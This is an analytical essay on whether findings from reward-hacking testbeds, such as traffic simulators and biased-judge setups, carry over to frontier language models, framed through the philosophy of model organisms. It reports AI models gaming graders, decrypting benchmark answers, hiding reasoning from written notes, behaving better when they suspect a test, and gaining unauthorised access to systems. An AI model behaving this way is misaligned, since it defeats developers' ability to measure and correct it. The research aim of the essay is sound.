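Biologists have argued for much longer than AI researchers about which differences between systems are critical. A *model organism* is a species that researchers study intensively in order to learn about others. AI researchers have borrowed the term for language models that they deliberately train to misbehave. The US National Institutes of Health drew up an official list of model organisms in 2000, which included the mouse, the rat, the zebrafish, the fruit fly, a roundworm and baker's yeast. Philosophers agree that these species have taught us a great deal about others, but they disagree about what justifies applying findings from flies to people. Several of their answers rely on something that a traffic simulator lacks.

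### What entitles a biologist to generalise?

Common ancestry is the obvious reason to expect findings in a model organism to hold in another species. Flies and people inherited many of their genes from the same ancestors, and the more basic a mechanism is, the less likely evolution is to have changed it. Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, conclude that a model organism is a *specimen*, a sample from a wider class to which the target also belongs. They contrast it with a theoretical model, such as a pair of equations for the numbers of predators and prey. The theorist chooses what goes into the equations, then checks whether their known features match those of real animals. Biologists who work on flies don't have to match features one by one, because shared descent already gives them reason to expect a match.

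Their clearest example is the colossal squid, which weighs about half a ton and lives so deep that nobody has measured the metabolism of a live one. Biologists instead measured smaller squid from the same family, inferred what the family's common ancestor was probably like, and used that to infer what the colossal squid is probably like. The estimate suggested that it needs far less food than other top predators of the southern oceans, so it may float and wait for prey instead of chasing it. This method partly avoids the extrapolator's circle, since biologists can establish that two squid are related without knowing the metabolism of both.

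Ankeny and Leonelli, in *Model Organisms*, agree that shared ancestry is essential but deny that it explains everything distinctive about these species. They describe an organism by its *representational scope*, the range of species to which researchers project the results, and its *representational target*, the range of phenomena they use it to study. Model organisms have a broad scope and a broad target. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, for example, researchers identified genes that control programmed cell death and later found corresponding genes in humans. They also use the worm to study development and physiology.

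A community sustains this breadth through what Ankeny and Leonelli call a *repertoire*: standard strains, stock centres, databases, shared techniques, reliable funding and a habit of exchanging data. These make results easier to compare and combine, but they can also make a species popular for reasons that have little to do with the target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), an internal study by the National Institutes of Health found that projects on model organisms won grants at a higher rate than applications in general. Some researchers now expose laboratory mice to microbes again, because standardisation has produced very clean, uniform animals that may be a poor guide to patients. Pan and colleagues' simulators have the beginnings of a repertoire, since several groups have tried mitigations in them. This makes it easier to compare mitigations,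 but it doesn't make the simulators more like a language model.

The philosopher Marcel Weber instead sees model organisms above all as instruments for causal inference, because researchers can intervene on one gene in a standardised fly and see what changes. Work on model organisms also produces methods that transfer well to other systems. Biologists developed a technique for switching on chosen genes in flies and later adapted it for frogs, zebrafish and mice. They didn't have to assume that these animals resemble flies, because they could see whether the technique worked. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly took their penalty from simulators to a small language model, where they could check it because they had a true reward for that model too. Researchers could also apply the penalty to a frontier model, but they would have no true reward to check it against.

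### Saying what the inference is

Choosing a good specimen doesn't settle what to infer from it. Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, argues that an organism represents its target through a *key*, a rule that translates the organism's properties into the target's, as a map's scale converts centimetres into kilometres. A *broad key* is the general background of theory, data and practice that Ankeny and Leonelli describe. A *local key* translates one property. For instance, a local key for converting a drug dose from mice to people might multiply the dose by the ratio of their body weights.

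Some local keys are more complicated. In vertebrates, one protein is mainly responsible for dividing the folded genome into separate regions. In fruit flies, its counterpart is present at only 28 per cent of the boundaries between these regions, and other proteins probably matter more. A biologist using flies to learn about human chromosomes therefore has to match groups of proteins by the job they do.

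Sartori's main point is that background knowledge can't justify a claim until a local key has made clear what the claim is. Many extrapolations fail to meet even this modest requirement. Sartori cites a study of how anaesthetics impair roundworm behaviour, which presents its results as relevant to humans but gives little detail about which human behaviours correspond to which worm behaviours. "Larger networks hack more" is similarly vague as a claim about frontier models until someone specifies what in those models corresponds to the width of a traffic network, and there is no accepted rule for making that conversion.

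An inference from a model to its target can follow a clear key and still be wrong. In the TGN1412 trial, researchers used a precise rule to infer a safe human dose from monkeys, but the volunteers fell seriously ill. Sartori would call the inference *derivationally correct*, since it followed the rule, but not *factually correct*.

Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda, in *Representing with model organisms*, go further and deny that the organism is a model at all, calling it a *carrier* instead. Researchers select part of it, interpret that part as a mechanism, and use the interpreted part as the model. Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda compare this to a hydraulic machine from around 1950 in which water flowing through pipes and tanks represents money flowing through an economy. The machine needs a pump, but the pump doesn't represent anything. Similarly, a well-known model of how flowers develop includes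 three kinds of gene activity in the growing tips of the thale cress, a small weed, and leaves out nearly everything else about the plant.

This answers one easy objection to simulator agents, that a car on a ramp looks nothing like a chatbot. The car is part of the carrier. If the model is the process by which training on a proxy produces a policy that lowers the true reward, then only that process has to resemble something in the target. It is harder to decide what to leave out. Someone might treat an agent's random starting behaviour as incidental when it is part of the mechanism.

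Sartori argues that specimens and theoretical models, which Levy and Currie contrast, differ only in degree, because inferences from models of every kind depend on background assumptions. That seems right, but the squid inference depends on the theory of evolution, which has more support than almost any other assumption a modeller could use. Testbed developers have no assumption with comparable support, whether or not we call their agents representations.

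### Surrogates, exemplars and Krogh organisms

Researchers also want different things from a stand-in. The biologist Jessica Bolker distinguishes between *exemplars*, which typify a larger group, and *surrogates*, which substitute for a particular target. The zebrafish is an exemplar in studies of how vertebrate embryos develop. A mouse in a drug trial is a surrogate for a patient. A surrogate has to respond to an intervention as its target would, at least in the respect under study, while an exemplar only has to be typical of its group. Ankeny and Leonelli object that the main model organisms often play both parts. This is a fair point about mice, but an animal can still meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

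An animal can even be informative without closely resembling the target. Doctors once used rabbits, and later the frog *Xenopus*, as pregnancy tests because these animals responded to hormones in a woman's urine. The frog was a reliable detector, though nobody took it for a model of human pregnancy. Green's *Animal Models of Human Disease* separates *predictive validity*, whether a model reliably predicts an outcome, from *face validity*, whether its symptoms resemble the target's, and *construct validity*, whether its underlying causes resemble the target's. Establishing predictive validity on its own, however, requires a record of past predictions and outcomes. Doctors could build that record for the frog test by waiting a few months.

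Biologists choose some animals because one trait is unusually easy to study. The Danish physiologist August Krogh wrote in 1929 that many problems can be studied most conveniently in some particular animal. Krogh and a colleague chose tortoises because the windpipe branches high in the neck, which let them examine each lung separately. Philosophers now call such species *Krogh organisms*. The most famous is a squid with a nerve fibre so thick that electrodes fit comfortably inside. Researchers usually don't draw general conclusions from Krogh organisms, because the trait that makes them convenient is often extreme.

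In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used the squid's giant nerve fibre to work out how nerve signals arise from the movement of sodium and potassium ions. They suggested that the mechanism might be the same elsewhere, because earlier experiments had shown that changing the concentrations of these ions had similar effects in tissue from many other organisms. Levy and Currie use the term *circumstantial evidence* for a rough similarity across many systems that makes a detailed finding in one of them likely to hold in the others. Unlike an argument from ancestry, this reasoning doesn't depend on the systems being related.

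According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hardalupas (2021) classifies deep neural networks as Krogh organisms, which means that, like the squid, they are useful for narrow problems. The argument is about using the networks as stand-ins for humans and other animals in research on perception and thought. Fruit flies belong to a definite group with a shared evolutionary history, which limits the species we can reasonably project results to. Neural networks share no such history with any animal, so there is no principled way to say which creatures they represent, or in what respects.

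Part of this argument does not apply when the target is another neural network, because nobody has to wonder whether silicon can do what a brain does. But it is still unclear which class a result extends to. "Neural networks" includes both a one-layer network with four units and a frontier model, and the shared name alone gives us no reason to expect results to hold across such a wide class.

### Are relatives alike where it matters?

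Common ancestry may be less of an advantage than it seems. LaFollette and Shanks argue that an animal can stand in for a person in a causal inference only if there are no causally relevant differences between them. Evolution makes such differences likely, since related species have adapted to different ways of life. They call the inference from relatedness to causal similarity the *modeler's phylogenetic fallacy*.

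Chimpanzees seem to bear them out. The genes that code for proteins are about 99 per cent the same in chimpanzees and humans. Yet in the 1980s and 1990s, AIDS researchers found that chimpanzees infected with HIV did not develop the symptoms seen in people. They turned to macaques infected with a related virus, cats infected with another, and mice altered to have more human immune responses. These animals are more distant relatives, but each reproduced some part of the disease. (Biologists later observed AIDS-like symptoms in wild chimpanzees infected with a monkey version of the virus, so the difference was less clear-cut than it had appeared.)

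Weber replies that biological mechanisms are arranged in levels. Species may differ greatly in what their organs or behaviour can do and still share the underlying mechanisms, so extrapolation is safer at the lower levels. Green agrees that many basic mechanisms are conserved but notes that the similarity doesn't always extend to the links between genes and diseases, or to how the body processes drugs. These are often what medical researchers want to know about.

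LaFollette and Shanks set the standard too high, however, since even two human patients differ in causally relevant ways. Steel's work on aflatoxin suggests that an inference can hold despite differences if researchers know which ones matter. The sceptics are still right that researchers can't learn this just from how closely two species are related.

Weber's idea has a plausible counterpart in AI. At a low level, all reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, in traffic agents and language models alike. But which exploit an agent finds, and when, depends on higher-level factors such as what it already knows and what its environment allows. Two systems that learn from reward in the same way may therefore find different exploits, a little like two species that share a genetic code but differ in other ways.

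### How often do animal results hold in people?

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen et al., 2024) combined 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Of the treatments tested in animals, 50 per cent went on to some study in humans, 40 per cent to a randomised controlled trial and 5 per cent to regulatory approval. But where researchers had tested a treatment in both animals and people, positive results agreed 86 per cent of the time.

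Neither figure measures how often the result of an animal experiment holds in people. A treatment can work in people and still miss approval because it has side effects, is no better than existing drugs or loses its funding. The 86 per cent covers only treatments that somebody thought promising enough to try on people, and journals are more likely to publish positive results, whether from animals or people. Ineichen and colleagues think the low approval rate may point to weaknesses in the design of both animal studies and early human trials, which would make the choice of species only part of the problem.

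A dispute over inflammation research shows that how well mice appear to match humans depends heavily on how researchers measure the match. In *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, Seok and colleagues (2013) compared changes in gene activity in people and mice after burns, injuries and exposure to a bacterial toxin. They compared the genes whose activity had changed significantly in humans with their counterparts in mice. The match was close to random, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation in one set of changes that the other accounts for) between 0.0 and 0.1.

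Two years later, Takao and Miyakawa (2015) reanalysed the same data and gave their paper almost the same title, with "greatly" in place of "poorly". They looked only at genes that had changed significantly in both species. Of these, 77 to 93 per cent had changed in the same direction, and rank correlations between the two species ranged from 0.43 to 0.68.

An invented example shows how both could be right. Suppose an injury changes 2,000 genes in humans and 1,000 in mice. Only 200 genes change in both, and 180 of these change in the same direction. Agreement is then 90 per cent among the genes that change in both species, but mice reproduce only 9 per cent of the human changes. A researcher who has only mouse data and wants to predict what happens in people needs a third figure, the share of mouse changes that also occur in humans in the same direction, which is 18 per cent.

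Takao and Miyakawa's selection of genes that change in both species is legitimate if the aim is to find out whether mice and humans share any of the response. But it overstates how well mice predict humans, since nobody can identify those genes without studying humans first. The same problem arises when comparing testbeds with frontier models. If researchers look only at loopholes that both a small agent and a frontier model exploit, they may find that a mitigation usually affects both in the same way. They still won't know how it affects the loopholes that only the frontier model exploits.

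### What could replace common ancestry?

Ancestry helps biologists extrapolate between species because related species inherit traits from the same source, including traits that nobody has measured. For AI systems, a substitute for ancestry would have to be another shared cause that makes their unmeasured behaviour alike, and there are at least four candidates.

| What two systems share | What it could make alike | Traffic agent and frontier model | Two language models |
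|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Initial weights, and the habits stored in them | No | Sometimes |
| Pretraining data | Knowledge and habits learned from text | No | Partly |
| Architecture | What is easy or hard to learn | Hardly | Usually |
| Training algorithm | How rewards change the policy | Broadly | Broadly |

A shared base model is the closest thing AI models have to common descent. Developers often train several models from one pretrained network, so those models start with the same weights. Developers can also keep a copy of this ancestor and test it, which biologists can't do with the extinct ancestor of today's squid. But further training can overwrite what a model inherited, and a hack that first appears during reinforcement learning was not inherited. At most, the models inherited whatever made the hack easy to find, such as knowledge of where programmers usually keep their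 tests.

Models built on different base models may still have learned from much of the same text, which is more like a shared environment than a shared ancestor. This overlap could lead them to the same tricks, since people have written a good deal about how to cheat on tests. A shared architecture is probably a weaker reason to expect similar behaviour, because the same type of network can learn to translate text or recognise images, depending on the data.

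Reinforcement learning is the only one of the four that traffic agents clearly share with frontier models, and it works differently from descent. Biologists distinguish *homologous* traits, which two species inherited from a common ancestor, from *homoplastic* ones, which evolved separately, like the wings of birds and insects. If a traffic agent and a language model both hack their rewards, the similarity is homoplastic, because each learned to do so independently when its training rewarded it. Homoplastic similarities can still support an inference, such as the one the squid researchers made when they compared the colossal squid's food needs with those of unrelated predators that hunt at speed. But such an inference depends on the two systems being under similar pressure and having similar means of responding to it, and researchers have to check both conditions.

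Family trees can also be a poor guide to shared traits. Bacteria pass genes to one another directly, even between distant lineages, and Levy and Currie note that this makes it hard to extrapolate from one species of bacteria to the rest. AI developers do something similar when they train one model on another's outputs. Two models from different companies might then share a behavior that no one would expect from their base models or official training data.

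Which kind of sharing matters most for reward hacking is an empirical question, and AI developers can investigate it more directly than biologists can, since biologists can't rerun vertebrate evolution with a different ancestor. Developers could train two models from the same base on different tasks, and two from different bases on the same tasks, and see which pair is more similar in how it reward hacks.

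### What kind of stand-in is a traffic agent?

A traffic agent is a poor exemplar of agents that learn from rewards, because an exemplar has to be typical and researchers chose this one largely because it takes little compute to train and is easy to score. Biologists have criticised model organisms for the same reason. Species that breed quickly in a laboratory tend to lack complex life cycles, so a biologist who studied only them would get a distorted picture of life in general. Frontier models have something like a complex life cycle, since they are pretrained on text and then go through several more stages of training, whereas a traffic agent learns one task from scratch.

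A reward-misspecification testbed fits the description of a Krogh organism much better. It is convenient because the experimenter knows its true reward at every moment and can retrain it at a dozen sizes. As with the squid's nerve fibre, the traits that make it easy to study also make it unlike most of the systems we care about.

Levy and Currie describe another use of organisms, as living theoretical models. In 1977, the biologist Michael Wade subjected populations of flour beetles to different kinds of selection to compare selection among groups with selection among individuals. His conclusions extended to any population with the right features, whether or not it was related to beetles. Pan and colleagues' experiments also make good sense as theoretical models. They show what can happen when an agent optimises a proxy that leaves something out, and they apply to a frontier model to the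 extent that its training has the same features.

The engineers with the new penalty, however, need a surrogate that responds to the penalty as their own model would. Traffic agents are convenient, but that is no reason to think they respond this way. Medical researchers who need a surrogate often alter the animal. They breed mice with suppressed immune systems and implant human cells or tissue, which removes some of the differences between mice and humans. The equivalent for reward hacking is a small language model that learns to write code against a flawed score, while a second, hidden score measures whether the code works. Such a model shares more with the target than a traffic agent does, but its true reward covers only tasks for which somebody could write a reliable hidden score.

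## At which stages does reward hacking run alike in simulator agents and language models?

Counting the features that a stand-in shares with a frontier model doesn't tell us which of them matter for reward hacking. Steel's method of comparing two systems stage by stage is more useful here. When hacking arises in training, it passes through up to five stages:

1. *Exploit*: the proxy reward gives some behaviour too high a score.
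2. *Ability*: the policy can carry out that behaviour.
3. *Exploration*: the policy happens to try it during training.
4. *Update*: training adjusts the network's weights so that the behaviour becomes more likely.
5. *Spread*: the behaviour carries over to other tasks.

The table compares the highway-merge agent, which learned to stop a car on the ramp, with a language model trained by reinforcement learning.

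| Stage | Traffic agent | Observable in the simulator | Language model | Observable in the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Average speed rewards stopping the car | Both rewards, for any policy | Judges have biases and tests miss errors | Only the flaws that somebody finds |
| Ability | Any network can stop a car | The score of a hand-written policy that stops | Depends on what the model has learned | How often the model succeeds when asked |
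| Exploration | Starts with random accelerations | Every action | Starts with habits learned from text | Every answer, though only known hacks are easy to count |
| Update | Makes high-scoring actions more likely | Both rewards as training continues | Makes high-scoring answers more likely | The proxy reward, but seldom the true reward |
| Spread | Hardly applies, as the agent has one task | Behaviour on other roads | Other prompts, judges and kinds of task | Behaviour on whatever tasks developers test |

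Simulator agents and language models are most alike at the update stage. Pan and colleagues trained their traffic agents with an algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for training language models, has the model write several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

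This similarity is of limited use, because an update can only reinforce what the policy has tried. Suppose a flawed judge adds 0.5 to the score of any answer that praises itself. If one of eight equally good answers does so, it scores about 0.44 above the group's average, and training favours it. If none does, the flaw doesn't affect the update. A model that praises itself in one answer in a thousand would do so in fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight. Whether training reinforces the flaw therefore depends heavily on the earlier stages, where traffic agents and language models differ more.

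### A judge with a known bias

The middle stages are hard to study in ordinary language model training, because a judge may have many biases at once and nobody has the true reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed that gets around both problems. In CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), one language model answers open-ended requests, and another scores the answers against a list of criteria. The researchers then add a bias of their own:

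$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b.$$

Here $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the judge's ordinary score, $b$ is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main experiments. The biased score is the proxy reward. The ordinary score stands in for the true reward, though less well than commute time does in a traffic simulator, since the ordinary judge presumably has biases too.

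Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two sets of tasks, one about following instructions and one about health. They tried four reward biases on each. The *lexical* bias rewarded particular words, the *tone* bias rewarded phrases such as good wishes, the *self-praise* bias rewarded answers that praised themselves, and the *format* bias rewarded a fixed three-part structure. Hacking occurred in six of the eight settings, meaning that the proxy reward kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell.

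| Tasks | Bias | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Tone | No hacking | | |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Health | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
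| Health | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Format | No hacking | | |

The onset step is the first at which the average gap between the two scores and the feature's share of top-scoring answers both pass their thresholds. Wang and colleagues tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result. The ranges cover the results from all 12 pairs, so they don't show how much the onset would vary between training runs. This definition doesn't require the ordinary score to fall, so it marks an earlier event than the drop in true reward that Pan and colleagues looked for.

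The benchmark scores come from separate tests of the same kind of task. Training without any added bias yielded 33.3 for instructions and 47.4 for health, and the hacking models scored lower in all six settings. Before training, the model had scored 31.7 and 42.8. Four of the six hacking models scored below that starting point, but the two trained with lexical and tone biases on health tasks scored slightly above it. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which compares a policy with its starting point, those two might not count as hacking.

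### How soon a model discovers an exploit

The onset varied sevenfold, from step 68 to step 478, with the same model, algorithm and bonus. Wang and colleagues attribute this to *discoverability*, which depends on how closely the rewarded feature goes together with good answers early in training. They measure it with an odds ratio:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_s\,(1 - p_f)}{p_f\,(1 - p_s)}.$$

Here $p_s$ is the share of successful answers with the feature, and $p_f$ is the share of failed answers with it. An answer counts as successful if its ordinary score is above 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common among successful answers, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common among failed ones. For example, self-praise would have a ratio of about 0.55 if it appeared in 12 per cent of successful answers and 20 per cent of failed ones.

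Within each set of tasks, a lower ratio went with a later onset. This is probably because training that reinforces good answers also reinforces the features common in them, while a feature common in bad answers has to make up for those answers' lower scores. If self-praising answers scored 0.3 lower on the ordinary scale, a bonus of 0.5 would give them a net advantage of only 0.2.

The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on few cases. If the order within each group of three were random, both groups would still match the prediction one time in 36. The ratio also doesn't predict the order of onsets across the two sets of tasks. The highest ratio, 1.09, goes with an onset at step 116, later than in two settings with lower ratios. Wang and colleagues calculated the ratios from the first 60 steps, and the earliest onset came soon after, at step 68, so the ratio for that setting may already reflect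 the beginnings of the hack. The relationship did hold in further runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

Discoverability is a promising quantity to compare across systems because it is an odds ratio, which, unlike a training step, means the same thing in each. A researcher could calculate it for stopping on the ramp by checking whether, early in training, commutes tend to be longer in runs where the car stops. For a frontier model, developers could estimate it by asking people to carefully judge a sample of answers from early in training. But they would have to know which feature to look for, which was already known in CHERRL.

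A hack that starts late can still be severe. Self-praise had the lowest odds ratio and the latest onset on both sets of tasks, and it led to the lowest benchmark scores. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that hacking was worst where proxy and true reward were negatively correlated. An exploit that conflicts with good work may take longer to find and do more damage once found, but two settings in one testbed are weak evidence for a general rule.

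### How fast the hack grows

How a hack develops after its onset depends on its *exploitability*, which Wang and colleagues link to the ability stage. They asked Qwen3-4B directly to produce each feature, 300 times per bias. The model succeeded in 100 per cent of attempts for the lexical bias, 98.67 per cent for tone, 95 per cent for self-praise and 66 per cent for format. Most of the hacks spread quickly after onset, becoming at least 40 per cent more frequent within 100 steps. The exception was the format hack, whose share of top-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 per cent, whatever the size of the bonus.

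A behaviour the model often gets wrong would plausibly spread slowly, but only one hacking run involved the format bias, so something else about that run could be the cause. The result also doesn't explain why only the larger traffic networks learned to stop the car, since the small ones could stop it too. The size threshold must have had another cause, perhaps how the networks explored or how well they predicted when stopping would increase the reward.

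The two settings without hacking show that exploration matters. In the same model, the tone bias took hold sooner than any other on health tasks but never on instructions, and the format bias took hold on instructions but never on health tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that the rewarded behaviour is rare in the setting where each bias failed to take hold, so the model might have needed much longer training to discover it. For example, a friendly closing wish comes naturally at the end of medical advice but not at the end of a formatting exercise.

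CHERRL also shows how well developers can detect hacking without the ordinary score. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the prompts, answers and proxy scores from each hacking run and let it compare early answers with late ones. It found all six onsets, with a total error of 120 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined a few answers and the model's written reasoning at each of 16 steps, missed three of the six. Hacks that change style gradually are easier to notice by comparing answers over time than by reading any single answer. However, the agent was built to look for this kind of shortcut, and each run contained only one.

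Evidence about the final stage is harder to interpret. On a general writing benchmark, most of the hacking models scored lower than models from unbiased training, so the damage extended beyond the training tasks. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, some hardly declined, and the self-praising model trained on instructions scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the hacks happened to suit its judge. If so, the hack also worked on a second judge, and the higher score doesn't indicate better answers.

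### Loopholes that nobody planted

Wang and colleagues built their exploits on purpose. A frontier model's training is more likely to contain flaws that its developers overlooked, and these may lead to hacking in a different way. Simulators can also have accidental flaws, such as the bug that let some of Pan and colleagues' Riverraid agents freeze the plane. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for such flaws in tasks that ask a model to fix a bug in real software. The model earns its reward if its *patch*, a change to the code, passes the task's tests.

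Rajan had a language model attack 49 such tasks by writing patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug, then ran each successful patch alongside the reference solution to see whether they behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 found a loophole in 22.4 per cent of tasks. Rajan originally reported 28.6 per cent, in June 2026, but the supposed exploits on three tasks turned out to be the correct fix. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found loopholes in 57.8 per cent of tasks when it saw part of the reference solution, and in 32 per cent when it did not.

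These figures show that the exploit and ability stages are hard to separate in a language model. The tests stayed the same, but the number of known loopholes depended on the auditor. In the traffic simulator, anyone can write down the two rewards and work out that stopping a car raises one and lowers the other, whether or not an agent ever learns to do it. With code, an audit by a weaker model will miss a loophole that only a more capable model can find.

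A loophole may also go unused, so Rajan examined patches that were already in training data. The developers of one coding model had fine-tuned it on attempts that passed their tests. Of 873 of these patches, 19.4 per cent behaved differently from the reference on a case that the bug report described, and a language model reviewer judged 6.9 per cent to be wrong fixes. The share judged wrong was 5.4 per cent in a second training set and 2.3 per cent in a third. No person checked these verdicts, and other model reviewers judged as many as 10.5 per cent of the patches in the first set to be wrong.

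Accidental loopholes differ from CHERRL's in at least two ways that could affect the later stages. CHERRL gives the same bonus for the same feature on every prompt, so each success makes the next more likely. Accidental loopholes vary from task to task. One patch skipped the item that the test examined, and another detected the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a table, but neither trick would work on the next task. Training could still reinforce a more general habit of tailoring code to the tests, but probably more slowly than with a uniform bonus, and the habit would be harder to define or count.

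Many of the accidental cases also look more like mistakes than tricks. One wrong fix loaded only 400 of 589 components, and of the nine wrong fixes in the third training set, seven were incomplete or broke something else. Rewarding such patches may teach a model to be careless rather than to cheat. It also isn't clear that rewarding them does much harm. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on whether leaky tests damage training, which found a difference of only 0.20 points on new problems. But Rajan also cites work in which hacks learned in a company's real coding environments led to broader misbehaviour. A traffic agent with a single task could not show such an extreme form of spread.

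### Knowledge of exploits and of graders

The exploration stage differs in language models because their training data includes text about software tests and benchmarks. A model can therefore try sophisticated exploits early on that random variation would almost never produce, such as the patch that recognised the test's random numbers.

Such knowledge can also let a model bypass the update stage. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted its answers. No training takes place during an evaluation, so the model was presumably applying general skills to a flaw it had never been rewarded for exploiting. In a traffic agent, an update has to reinforce every hack. Hacking that bypasses the update breaks one of the conditions for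 Steel's method, that every path to the outcome runs through the stages being compared. A mitigation that acts on the update might therefore stop all hacking in the simulator but not this kind of hacking in a language model.

Language models can also reason about how they will be graded, whereas a traffic agent observes nothing about its reward or training algorithm. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model sometimes reasoned about graders and planted false variables to fool automatic checks. Some of this reasoning was absent from the model's written notes, and researchers found it only by examining its internal activity. Developers who rely on a model's notes to observe the exploration stage could therefore miss such reasoning.

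Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, reports that the later Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how GRPO reinforces behaviour. In principle, a model that understands the update could choose its answers to influence how training changes it. Cam proposes removing documents about specific training environments and tests from models' training text. This would make a language model a little more like a simulator agent, though Cam's case for the proposal is mostly conceptual so far.

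### Recognising a test

Testing the frontier model itself still requires extrapolation, even though the weights, training data and architecture are identical. People want to know how the model behaves in use, and it may behave differently in a test if it can distinguish testing from use. The model under test is then the model system, and the same model in use is the target.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a planted loophole, and the model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. When peralice added a line to the prompt describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent (Fable 5.1).

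Even the 34 per cent may be too low as an estimate of what Fable 5.2 would do in use, because the model could have suspected a test without the extra line. Suppose it did so in 40 per cent of those attempts and, as when told, cheated in 7 per cent of them. To reach 34 per cent overall, it must have cheated in 52 per cent of the attempts where it had no suspicion:

$$0.4 \times 7 + 0.6 \times 52 = 34.$$

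The 40 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows that a test could miss much of the cheating it is meant to measure if the model suspects it is being tested.

Planted loopholes may also be a poor guide to accidental ones, because a model may notice that a loophole was planted. Across all of peralice's planted loopholes, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent. Yet Fable 5.2 exploited an accidental flaw in a task from a public benchmark, and peralice's impression was that the two models take advantage of weak graders about equally often. Somebody who looked only at the planted loopholes would conclude that Fable 5.2, the newer model, had largely stopped hacking. The work took a few days and peralice calls it very tentative, and one task can't establish a rate. But the result points to a weakness that traffic testbeds don't have,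 since a traffic agent can't suspect that someone planted the flaw in its reward.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own investigations, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were the most aware of their situation among its recent models, and that the company accepts that awareness of being tested affects its confidence in a model's safety. The two are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mythos 5.2 also showed less tendency to escape from its sandbox, a closed-off test environment, in the company's controlled tests (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). Better training could explain such an improvement, but so could better recognition of tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree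 over which of the two explains why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

How often a model recognises a test is weak evidence of how much this changes its behaviour. cheema quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction.

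A model's belief that it is being tested can make its behaviour better or worse. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that a model's reasoning about being tested reduced its covert actions. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a test of skill. A developer therefore can't treat the rate of hacking in a test as a lower bound for the rate in use, because some models may hack more when they think nothing is at stake.

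A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The test instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. If a model behaves worse whenever it believes it is in a simulation, training it in obvious simulations could leave in place that behaviour, which could then appear in real tasks that look artificial enough.

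## Do findings carry over from one language-model testbed to another?

Checking a testbed result against a frontier model in use is hard, but researchers can check it against a second testbed. Two testbeds usually resemble each other more than either resembles deployment, since both tend to have short tasks, planted loopholes and an automatic way of counting hacks. If a result doesn't carry over from one testbed to another, there is therefore little reason to expect it to carry over to deployment. The exception is when the target is known to resemble the first testbed more than the second, as people resemble dogs more than rats in their response to statins. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because the result may depend on something that both testbeds share and deployment lacks.

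Researchers use "transfer" to describe two different tests. Sometimes they train a model in one setting and check whether it hacks in another, to learn whether the behaviour spreads. Other times they repeat a comparison, such as how much models hack on easy and hard tasks, in a second setting to see whether the finding holds. The engineers with the new penalty need findings that hold across settings, since they won't train their model in anyone else's testbed.

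### Twelve models and four ways to cheat

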